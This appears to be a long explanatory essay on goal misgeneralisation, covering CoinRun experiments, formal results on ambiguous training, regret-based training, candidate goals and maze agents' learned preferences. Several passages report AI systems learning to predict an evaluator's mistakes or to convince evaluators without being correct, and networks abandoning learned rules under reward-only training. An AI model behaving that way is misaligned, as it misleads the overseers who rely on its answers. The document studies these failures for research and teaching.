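Paul objects that a decision based on other people's experiences isn't authentic, because it leaves out the person's own perspective. Pettigrew answers that the person is using the survey to learn about themselves. They would stop relying on it if they found out that the parents surveyed had completely different values from theirs in every other part of life, whereas someone following the majority would have no reason to stop. Pettigrew's answer seems right, and it also applies to Anne, who can take her lifelong dread of parenthood into account when she decides how far the research applies to her.

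The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different objection, that the survey doesn't give the person knowledge of the probabilities. If 20% of adoptive parents give parenthood a utility of 10, 60% give it 3 and 20% give it −12, the expected utility is 1.4 and the person should apply to adopt. But the person also belongs to other groups, and the figures for those may differ. Pettigrew points out that a doctor has the same problem when a treatment has cured 98% of patients in a trial but might work less well for patients like the one they are treating. So if Moss is right, the difficulty isn't specific to new experiences.

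People can also draw on their own past experience. *Expecting the Unexpected*, another reply to Paul, argues that even a transformative experience resembles familiar ones in some ways, and that this partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. On this view, tea jelly and parenthood differ only in degree. Someone who has cared for a sick relative knows something about broken sleep and responsibility, even if they can't know what it is like to love their own child.

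Parenthood can also change what a person values. Suppose someone would always give remaining childless a utility of 6. They now give adopting a utility of 2, but would give it 8 once they were a parent. Pettigrew suggests taking a weighted average of the utilities the person would have at different times. If the present and the future count equally, adopting is worth 5, so remaining childless is better. If the future counts three times as much as the present, adopting is worth 6.5 and is better.

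Pettigrew doesn't settle how to choose the weights. Giving most of the weight to present values could lead someone to reject parenthood just because they aren't a parent yet. But giving a lot of weight to future values could require a left-wing voter to defer to the right-wing views they may hold in old age.

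## What happens when several goals fit every known ranking?

Several goals that fit every known ranking can still rank the next outcome differently, and an agent may confidently follow the wrong one. The drinks robot's two possible goals, more caffeine and stronger taste, gave the same ranking of coffee, tea and water but ranked decaf differently. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence so far fits more than one answer.

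Goals that fit every known ranking often diverge when features that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI that still used the old definition would treat heart transplants as killings and arrest the surgeons.

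*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a real case from machine learning, a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in their chest to treat it. A program that learns to diagnose collapsed lungs from these X-rays may learn to look for the drain instead. It then does worse on untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis.

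### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Their best-known experiment used a simple video game called CoinRun.

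The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't just memorise a few routes. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

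In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the agent's score couldn't be used to tell which goal it had learned. "Go to the wall" also fitted the training. To distinguish this goal from "go right", the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to its predictions. So the actor and the critic had learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

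Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a wrong goal when it is simpler than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, though people care more about things like food and love. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares more than 100 training pipelines to study whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training.

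CoinRun is an old, small experiment, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. The report distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers give a model poorly represents what they want. In one case of misspecification, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. CoinRun's reward was specified correctly, since only the coin earned points.

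### Why a perfect training record doesn't settle the goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this problem into a formal result. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and U is the utility function that the developers reward. A training environment is ambiguous between U and another utility function, Ũ, if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation:

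argmax E[U | π, σ] = argmax E[Ũ | π, σ], for every σ in S

Here S is the set of training situations, E is the expected value, and argmax gives the policies that maximize it. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, in some possible situation, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly according to U.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, training may produce an agent that misgeneralises. They assume that the training method could output any agent that acts optimally in training. The proof is short, and CoinRun can illustrate it:

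1. Imagine an agent that is perfect at going right in every possible level, including levels outside training.
2. In the training levels, its policies are optimal for "go right". Because the environment is ambiguous, they are also optimal for "get the coin".
3. The agent therefore has a perfect training record, so the training method could output it.
4. In some level outside training, the best ways to go right are very bad ways to get the coin, so the agent misgeneralises there.

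The definition of ambiguity compares only optimal policies, so an environment can be ambiguous between two goals even if they disagree about which of two suboptimal routes is worse. A perfect training record can therefore be consistent with more goals than a full ranking of the training outcomes would be.

The result doesn't give the probability of misgeneralisation. Real training methods favour some goals over others, and a method that happened to favour goals about coins could produce the intended agent. But developers who rely on such a tendency need to know which goals their method favours, and they can't learn that from the agent's training score.

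A better world model doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent in the proof can know exactly where the coin is and what would happen if it picked the coin up.

Even perfect feedback in training may not determine which goal a model learns. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer who never makes a mistake on the training examples. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would think. These goals lead to different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other case, a method that accepts any agent with a perfect record may produce one that predicts the evaluator's opinion.

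If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, an agent earns more by repeating those mistakes than by giving its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, every agent that does as well as possible in training will predict the evaluator. In this case, the training data does separate the two goals, but it rewards the wrong one.

### Is a wrong answer worse than no answer?

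When an agent meets a new outcome, it may have no answer if it has only a preference ordering, but with a goal model it may have a confident answer that is wrong. Langosco and colleagues argue that competent pursuit of a wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that keeps its abilities in a new situation can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while one that loses them can only cause accidents.

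Having no answer is safer when the agent can notice the gap and do something harmless, such as stop and ask. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its ranking of a new outcome is right. Acting on the ranking gains 1 if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. Holding back gains and loses nothing. Acting is then worth 0.9 − 0.1L on average, so the agent should hold back if L is more than 9. If holding back loses 2, the agent should hold back only if L is more than 29.

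Sometimes an agent has no harmless option. A driverless car that meets something unfamiliar on a motorway has to choose, because stopping in the fast lane can also cause harm. If its goal doesn't rank the options, some other rule, such as braking by default or continuing at the same speed, will determine what it does. That rule may be worse than an imperfect goal, especially if the car's designers never considered the situation.

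In CoinRun, an agent that stands still never gets the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. When the coin was in a random place, the program still got it in 55.5% of levels. In this game, a wrong goal is much better than no goal, because it does no harm and often leads to the coin by accident.

The calculation above also assumes that the agent has some doubt about its goal. An agent that has learned only "go right" would not take the 10% chance of error into account. To prevent its mistake, developers can train it in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions or have it keep considering several possible goals.

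### Training on situations that separate the goals

A few training examples that separate the possible goals can greatly change which one the agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere.

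In CoinRun, the researchers knew which goals they needed to separate. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a method that doesn't require developers to know the wrong goal in advance. In one example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese", but "go to the corner" usually works as well.

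Ordinary training optimises the average reward over the training levels but rarely reaches the exact maximum. Suppose it can stop anywhere within ε of that maximum, with the total reward in each level scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training may stop at this agent.

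Levels that separate the goals may be much more common after training. If they make up a share β of the new levels, and an agent with the wrong goal can lose more than C in each of them, its average loss can exceed βC. For example, if 1% of the training levels separate the goals, the agent's average loss in training is at most 0.01. If 90% of the new levels separate the goals and C is 0.5, its average loss can exceed 0.45.

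The alternative is to train for minimax regret. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the highest expected reward any policy could get there and the agent's expected reward. Minimax training tries to make the agent's largest regret as small as possible. An agent that ignores the cheese may have a tiny average loss, but it has a large regret in any level where the cheese is far from the corner. The agent can't reduce its largest regret without learning to do well in these levels, however rare they are.

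Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of the best expected reward under any mix of the same levels. In the basic version of the theorem, the agent can see which level it is in, so it could in principle play every level optimally, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. An agent within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret under any mix is also at most ε.

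The researchers tested the idea in three small grid worlds. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained with none. The table shows roughly how many separating levels the agent needed under ordinary training to reliably learn the intended goal.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
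| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

They compared this with two methods that estimate the agent's regret in each level, keep a collection of the levels with the highest estimates, and train on those. One also edits the levels it keeps by making small random changes. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods avoided misgeneralisation when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The editing method did best when the researchers gave it the exact maximum reward for each level. It was then highly robust in all three worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals.

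The theorem describes perfect regret-based training, which the actual methods sometimes fell short of. A method that only replays levels can't use a separating level until it has come across one. With very few such levels, most versions eventually failed. The editing method could work without any at the start, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

Estimating regret is also difficult. In most real tasks nobody knows the highest possible reward, so the practical version of each method uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. This works badly in Keys and Chests, because the separating levels have ten keys and only three chests, and the agent rarely gets a high reward there by chance. The method therefore underestimates how much better the agent could do, and neglects the levels it should focus on. With these estimates, the editing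 method did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train the agent in situations that separate the possible goals, and reward it correctly there. The engineer who misses subtle bugs can't give correct rewards, so more training on difficult code would only make the model better at predicting the engineer's mistakes.

### Keeping several candidate goals

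An agent can also keep several goals that fit its training and choose among them later. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong includes this in concept extrapolation, his term for extending a concept or goal to new situations while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes an AI that gets a reward for images of happy people. Every smiling face in its training data has the word "happy" written on the image, and every unsmiling face has "sad". Later, the AI learns to change the text, so it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants it to recognise then that its reward could have been about either the faces or the text, and to generate both as candidate goals.

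Training several copies of an agent isn't a reliable way to generate different candidates because, as Lee and colleagues point out, ordinary copies share a bias towards simple features. For example, ten CoinRun agents might all learn to go right.

Lee and colleagues instead train one network with several outputs, called heads. In their example, the network learns to tell cows from camels, but every cow in the labelled pictures is on grass and every camel is on sand. Each head has to label these pictures correctly. They also give the network new, unlabelled pictures, including cows in the desert, and train the heads to give statistically independent answers about them. One head may then learn to recognise the animal and another the background.

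Rewarding the heads only for disagreeing would work less well. If one head recognised the background, another could use the same background to give the opposite answer in every new picture. The two would disagree completely without having learned different features.

Once the heads have learned different features, one label for a cow in the desert can show which head to use. In tests where the wrong feature perfectly matched the training labels, the method did better with four labels from the new data than two other methods did with 128.

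The new images also help narrow down which candidates to consider. Armstrong describes a program that learns to tell images of a zero above a zero from images of a 1 above a 1. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could use hundreds, because each curve of each digit is enough to identify the image. If the new images show a zero above a 1, the useful candidates are "read the top digit" and "read the bottom digit". If they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, different candidates matter.

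Armstrong and colleagues applied this approach to CoinRun. After ordinary training with the coin on the right, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any rewards. Their algorithm compared the agent's observations from these levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to going right and getting the coin.

One agent, called "prudent", maximised the average of the two candidate goals. For the other agent, the algorithm could show a person two images, one for each goal, and the person would choose the one that showed success. That agent then practised in the new levels using the chosen goal as its reward.

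| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent beat the simple program by less than four percentage points, which may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent with the chosen goal beat the program by 16 points and sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so it had clearly learned something about coins.

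The paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and we can't easily tell how many of these misses were due to poor play because there was no comparison agent trained on randomly placed coins. Unlike the ordinary agent, the best agent also practised in the new levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the experiment covers only one game.

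### When the candidates conflict

An agent that can't ask may be able to find a compromise. In the interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidates' values, so that each further gain on one goal counts for less. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between goals A and B, and an hour on B produces twice as much value as an hour on A. If the agent maximises total value, it spends all 100 hours on B. If it instead maximises log x + log 2(100 − x), where x is the number of hours spent on A, it spends 50 hours on each. The factor of 2 only adds a constant, so the agent doesn't need to know how to compare a unit of A with a unit of B.

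Averaging doesn't work when the candidate goals are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines someone who has always wanted a high bank balance. This fits both the goal "I want it to be high" and the goal "I want it to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and then I want it to be low". After that point, anything good for one goal is bad for the other, so if the agent averages them, they cancel out and every balance ties.

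Armstrong agrees that strictly opposed goals are hard to combine. He proposes that the agent ignore a sudden reversal unless there is evidence for it, such as the person having said they plan to cash out. This is sensible, and scientists treat similar hypotheses about nature the same way. But the agent has to know that the length of the blockchain is irrelevant, and Armstrong acknowledges that people decide such things using their own judgement. Dietrich and List had a similar problem, since their observer had to decide in advance which properties could plausibly matter.

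### Knowing when to ask

An agent could also ask for help whenever it is unsure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always on the right, and an expert agent, which stood in for a human supervisor, with coins in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent was unsure enough about its next move, the expert chose the move.

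Asking for help improved the agent's results, even when it asked very rarely. But it usually asked too late, most often after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked better, probably because the agent then got more help early in the level.

The agent was uncertain about its next move but not about its goal. An agent that wants to go right has no reason for doubt when the coin is in the middle of the level.

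The researchers also tried a program that looked for unusual observations. It did better than relying on the agent's own uncertainty, but no better than asking at random. To see how much room there was for improvement, they then trained two more programs directly on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask, which wouldn't usually be possible in practice. Both did far better than asking at random.

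The program that received the game's images requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other program received only the agent's internal representation of those images. It requested help 6.1% of the time when a coin was present and 13.4% of the time when there was none, mostly near ledges, where many of its training levels had coins.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably didn't include the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic. An agent that doesn't represent coins can't consider "get the coin", however many candidate goals it keeps. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm avoided this problem by working from images of the game, but it needed images from the new levels before it could propose the right goal.

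## What do trained agents prefer among objects they were never trained to compare?

Trained agents tend to prefer objects that share features with the ones that earned them rewards, and these preferences can be surprisingly consistent. The CoinRun experiments showed which of two or three goals an agent had learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young wanted to solve a broader problem, predicting from an agent's training alone how it would rank objects it had never had to choose between.

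### The mazes

Each maze was a grid of 8 by 8 squares, and each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent saw an image of the maze and moved one square at a time. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it. The goal was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible objects.

Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one for each object, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal, producing 96 two-stage agents. All 108 agents saw only one object at a time, so training never rewarded them for choosing between two. Brown and Young trained another 190 agents in one or two stages that included distractors, which were objects that earned no reward.

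To test the agents, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 moves. They added a colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair 100 times. Only 66 of the pairs consist of two of the original 12 objects. The others include at least one colour or shape that was never part of a goal.

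### One score per object

The agents could have behaved erratically in these tests. To find out, Brown and Young checked whether each agent's choices fitted a single score for each object, with the chance of choosing A over B depending only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This requirement is stricter than transitivity. If an agent picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at odds of 2 to 1, it has to pick A over C at odds of 6 to 1.

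The researchers fitted the scores with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. For each agent, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, where the difference was under 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

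This is good evidence that the agents had something close to a preference ordering, but it doesn't show how to extend one to new objects. Each object appears in 23 pairs, so both objects in a held-out pair had usually appeared in many of the pairs used for fitting.

### What the agents valued

To see which features mattered, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects. But one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

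The agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training through the second. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. After 3 million steps in which it got no reward for blue objects or diamonds, it still strongly favoured both.

Existing values could also keep new ones from forming. When an agent trained on a red diamond went on to train on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It may have valued crosses less because an agent that already heads for anything red can earn plenty of reward from red crosses without learning to value their shape. In the training records, agents usually did worse for a while after the goal changed, but some didn't, apparently because they were already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

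Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone. Brown and Young based their model partly on the Rescorla–Wagner model, which explains blocking in this way.

When the two goals shared a feature, the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Agents often valued crosses less if the cross came second. Order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

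### Training as a projection

Brown and Young's latent policy gradients model starts with an additive rule in which an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Doing nothing has a value of 0. If an object with value V is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^V / (1 + e^V), so the agent has a 50% chance of reaching an object worth 0.

Training then changes the feature values until the goal's total reaches a target. Many combinations of values would give the right total, and the model moves to the nearest one. In geometrical terms, the agent's current weights are a point in space, the weights that give the goal its target value form a flat surface called a hyperplane, and training projects the point straight onto that surface:

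new w = w + [(T − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here w is the list of weights, and φ lists the goal's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest. S is a table that controls how strongly training affects each feature, v is the goal's value before this stage (φ · Sw), and T is the target. Double bars denote the length of the enclosed list, treated as a vector.

Suppose S gives every colour a weight of 1 and every shape a weight of 2, with no effects between features, and that the target is 5 and all values start at 0. A feature's weight scales both how much training changes w and how much that change in w adds to the feature's value, so a shape gains four times as much value as a colour.

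1. The agent trains on a red cross. Its value has to rise from 0 to 5, so red gains 1 and cross gains 4. A black cross is now worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1, although the agent has never seen either.
2. The agent trains on a black cross. This is already worth 4, so it only has to rise by 1. Black gains 0.2 and cross gains 0.8. Red stays at 1, because no red object appears in this stage.

The black cross is now worth 5, but the red cross, the old goal, is worth 1 + 4.8 = 5.8. With both in the maze, the agent would go to the red cross about 69% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only the black one.

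The example also reproduces the other findings. The agent still values red, and black has gained only 0.2 instead of the 1 it would have gained without the earlier training. If the second goal had been a black ring, which shares neither color nor shape with a red cross, black would have gained 1 and ring 4. Both goals would then be worth 5, whichever the agent was trained on first.

Brown and Young fitted a less simple set of weights to their data, with a separate strength for each of the ten features. The weights for blue and red are higher than the one for diamonds, so shape doesn't always beat colour. Training on one feature can also change the value of another. For example, training on a cross makes rings less attractive, and training on a diamond makes circles more attractive, so circles have a value even though no agent trained on one. Feature values start slightly below zero, and the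 target is about 1.43.

The fitted numbers can go through the same formula as the simple ones.

| Object | Simple weights, after red cross | Simple weights, after both stages | Fitted weights, after red cross | Fitted weights, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 5.8 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Black cross | 4 | 5 | 0.73 | 1.43 |
| Red ring | 1 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| Black ring | 0 | 0.2 | −2.05 | −2.03 |

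The agent still prefers the goal it was trained on first. In a maze with both crosses, the fitted model predicts that the agent will reach the red one first 60% of the time, the black one first 32% of the time, and neither 8% of the time. If training starts with the black cross instead, the black cross has the higher value, but only by 1.77 to 1.43. The rings have negative values, so the agent would usually ignore a red ring even if it were the only object in the maze.

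### How good are the predictions?

The model has 57 parameters, which are the same for all 298 agents. They are the 55 entries of S and two that set the target and the starting values. The model takes a description of an agent's training and predicts how often the agent will reach each of two objects or neither. Brown and Young measured the model's errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and compared the model with several alternatives.

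| Method | Numbers fitted | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all three results as equally likely | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Use only the last stage of training | 57 | 0.2041 |
| Leave out effects between features | 12 | 0.1765 |
| Leave these out, but let colour and shape interact | 67 | 0.1605 |
| Ignore the order of the stages | 57 | 0.1534 |
| Full model | 57 | 0.1513 |
| Measure feature values separately for each agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
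| Measure object scores separately for each agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

The last two methods fit each agent's observed choices directly, so they can't predict an agent's choices from its training. They show the best that an additive rule, or any set of scores, could do. The full model achieves 79% of the improvement over guessing that is possible with a separate score for every object and agent. When the researchers held back a quarter of the training histories, the error for those was barely higher, at 0.1532.

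The model also worked on agents trained differently from those it was fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.1851, about half the error from guessing.

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages barely affects them. The old goal's advantage in the worked example comes from that order, so it explains only a small part of how the agents' preferences varied.

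The table also suggests that the agents' preferences weren't fully additive. Even the best possible feature values for each agent give an error about a third higher than separate object scores do. Letting colour and shape interact also improved the model that had no effects between features. The researchers didn't test a model with both the interaction and those effects.

Like any additive rule, the model can rank new combinations of known features but has no value for a new feature. It can rank green objects and circles only because the researchers fitted it to test results that included them. If someone added a star-shaped object to the mazes, S would have no entry for stars, and the researchers would have to test some agents with stars before the model could rank them.

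### Training that opposes an old preference

In the worked example, red keeps its value because the second stage gives the agent no reason to avoid red objects. The prediction changes if the red cross is present as a distractor while the agent trains on the black cross, because going to the red cross then wastes time. According to the model, the first update raises the value of black and lowers the value of red by almost the same amount. It barely changes the value of crosses, since both objects are crosses.

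Later work in a different setting found that new training can quickly erase earlier behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes networks that learned rules of conduct from humans and then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only completing the task. After five encounters with each situation, the networks broke the rules more than 99% of the time at all four learning rates tested. When the researchers replayed the old examples during the new training, the networks broke the rules at most 0.01% of the time.

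The two results are compatible because Brown and Young's second stage mostly left the old values alone, whereas the sandbox rewarded behaviour that conflicted with the old rules. So an agent's old preferences may last a long time if later training doesn't conflict with them, and disappear quickly if it does.

### A different random seed

Nobody appears to have replicated Brown and Young's experiments. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single random seed (the number that determines a network's starting weights and training mazes). An earlier study of similar agents suggests that the choice of seed matters.

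Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which suggests that colour matters more than shape, the opposite of Brown and Young's general finding. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze to find out why (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

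They first trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the seed. Most of these also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation seems to be how computers store colours. An image has separate channels for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at either the red or the green channel. An agent that has learned to use the green channel will also respond to a green line, while one that uses the red channel won't. Both do equally well in training, and the random seed helps determine which channel an agent uses. An apparent preference for shape may therefore be a preference for a colour channel.

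Some seeds also produced unusual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

Brown and Young avoided the problem with yellow, since red, green and blue each use one channel. They also argue that having many similar training histories partly makes up for using only one seed for each. This is reasonable for their averages, because a model based only on the agents' training could not have predicted their preferences so well if luck had determined most of them. But single agents, such as the one that kept favouring blue objects and diamonds, could have turned out differently with another seed.

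The findings are also limited because all the agents used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network, a convolutional network, which earlier research had found to favour shape over colour when classifying images. In addition, the objects came from a grid of colours and shapes, but many goals don't have such separable parts. For example, it isn't obvious which features one would add up to get the value of a friendship.

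### Do the scores reveal a goal?

The scores summarise what an agent does, and they could fit equally well whether or not the agent has an internal goal. It might compare two objects and choose the more valuable one, or it might move towards patches of the image that look like crosses. The ten weights in the projection model are part of the researchers' description of the agents' behaviour. Brown and Young didn't look for them among the 4.8 million parameters of each agent's network.

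Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measurements of this kind cannot reveal an objective goal, only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat.

Brown and Young's tests answer part of this objection. They varied colour and shape separately, so they could distinguish an agent that pursues only red crosses from one that pursues any cross. But no set of tests can vary everything. These mazes can't show whether the agents would care about an object's size, for example.

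Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of curing as many patients as possible. In its training, treatment A cures 40% of patients and treatment B cures 60%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. One world model that fits all the training data implies that B cures 80% of these patients and A cures 20%. Another fits the data equally well but implies that A cures 80% and B cures 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't tell which treatment it will choose.

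Researchers can get stronger evidence by looking inside an agent and changing what they find. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right part of a maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Its network contained channels, which are grids of numbers that each form a rough map of the maze, and the researchers found 11 whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. By changing one number out of 32,768, they could often make the agent ignore the real cheese and walk to a place they had chosen.

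They also copied the activity of these channels from one maze into another. The agent's preferred move at a key junction changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels help steer the agent towards cheese. They aren't the whole mechanism, because moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing the channels did.

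The cheese agent was also more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the junction in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for how far the agent had to walk. A single score for cheese would not show this effect. Brown and Young's scores average over many mazes, so they also don't show whether an agent's preference depends on where the objects are.

Other agents may not keep a separate representation of each goal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that had to collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, to open locks on the way to a gem. With the locks gone, it could go straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. The same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, but at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every number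 in one layer of the network made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of trials.

Some agents that pursue goals competently may not represent those goals explicitly. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports on an agent that gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters in Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft. The researcher used the agent's internal activity to train simple programs, called probes, to predict what it would do next, such as which item it would gather. These probes did no better than probes given only the agent's view of the game, so there was no sign that the agent kept track of a current goal.

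Yet its behaviour was easy to redirect by changing a small fraction of its weights. The researcher gave copies of the agent extra training, each on a single task such as killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original do as well as the copy. The researcher interprets this as a sign that the agent has a set of reflexes tied to particular goals, with no general ability to plan towards any goal.

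A failed search for a goal isn't conclusive, because researchers may be looking in the wrong place. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a program couldn't tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But they also point out that networks can do the same task with very different weights. Their result therefore doesn't rule out finding goals in a network's activity, where Mini and colleagues found a representation of the cheese.

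Examining a model's internal activity can also help to interpret puzzling behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way across a grid that contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. An observer might conclude that the model valued keys, or that it was bad at navigating. In related tests, the researchers decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and its moves broadly fitted that map. They could therefore judge a move against the model's map as well as the real grid.

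Someone could combine these methods to test whether the scores of Brown and Young's agents correspond to anything inside the agents. If an agent has channels that track crosses, weakening those channels should lower its scores for all four colours of cross and leave its ranking of the other objects mostly unchanged.

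## How do language models extend their preferences to new cases?

Language models learn to predict text, and developers then typically train them further to act as helpful assistants. Unlike the drinks robot faced with decaf, they can usually rank a new outcome, because they will answer almost any question about which of two outcomes they prefer. It is harder to tell whether their answers about new outcomes follow from their answers about old ones. They do to some extent, but a little extra training or a change of role can shift a model's preferences on many unrelated subjects.

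### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

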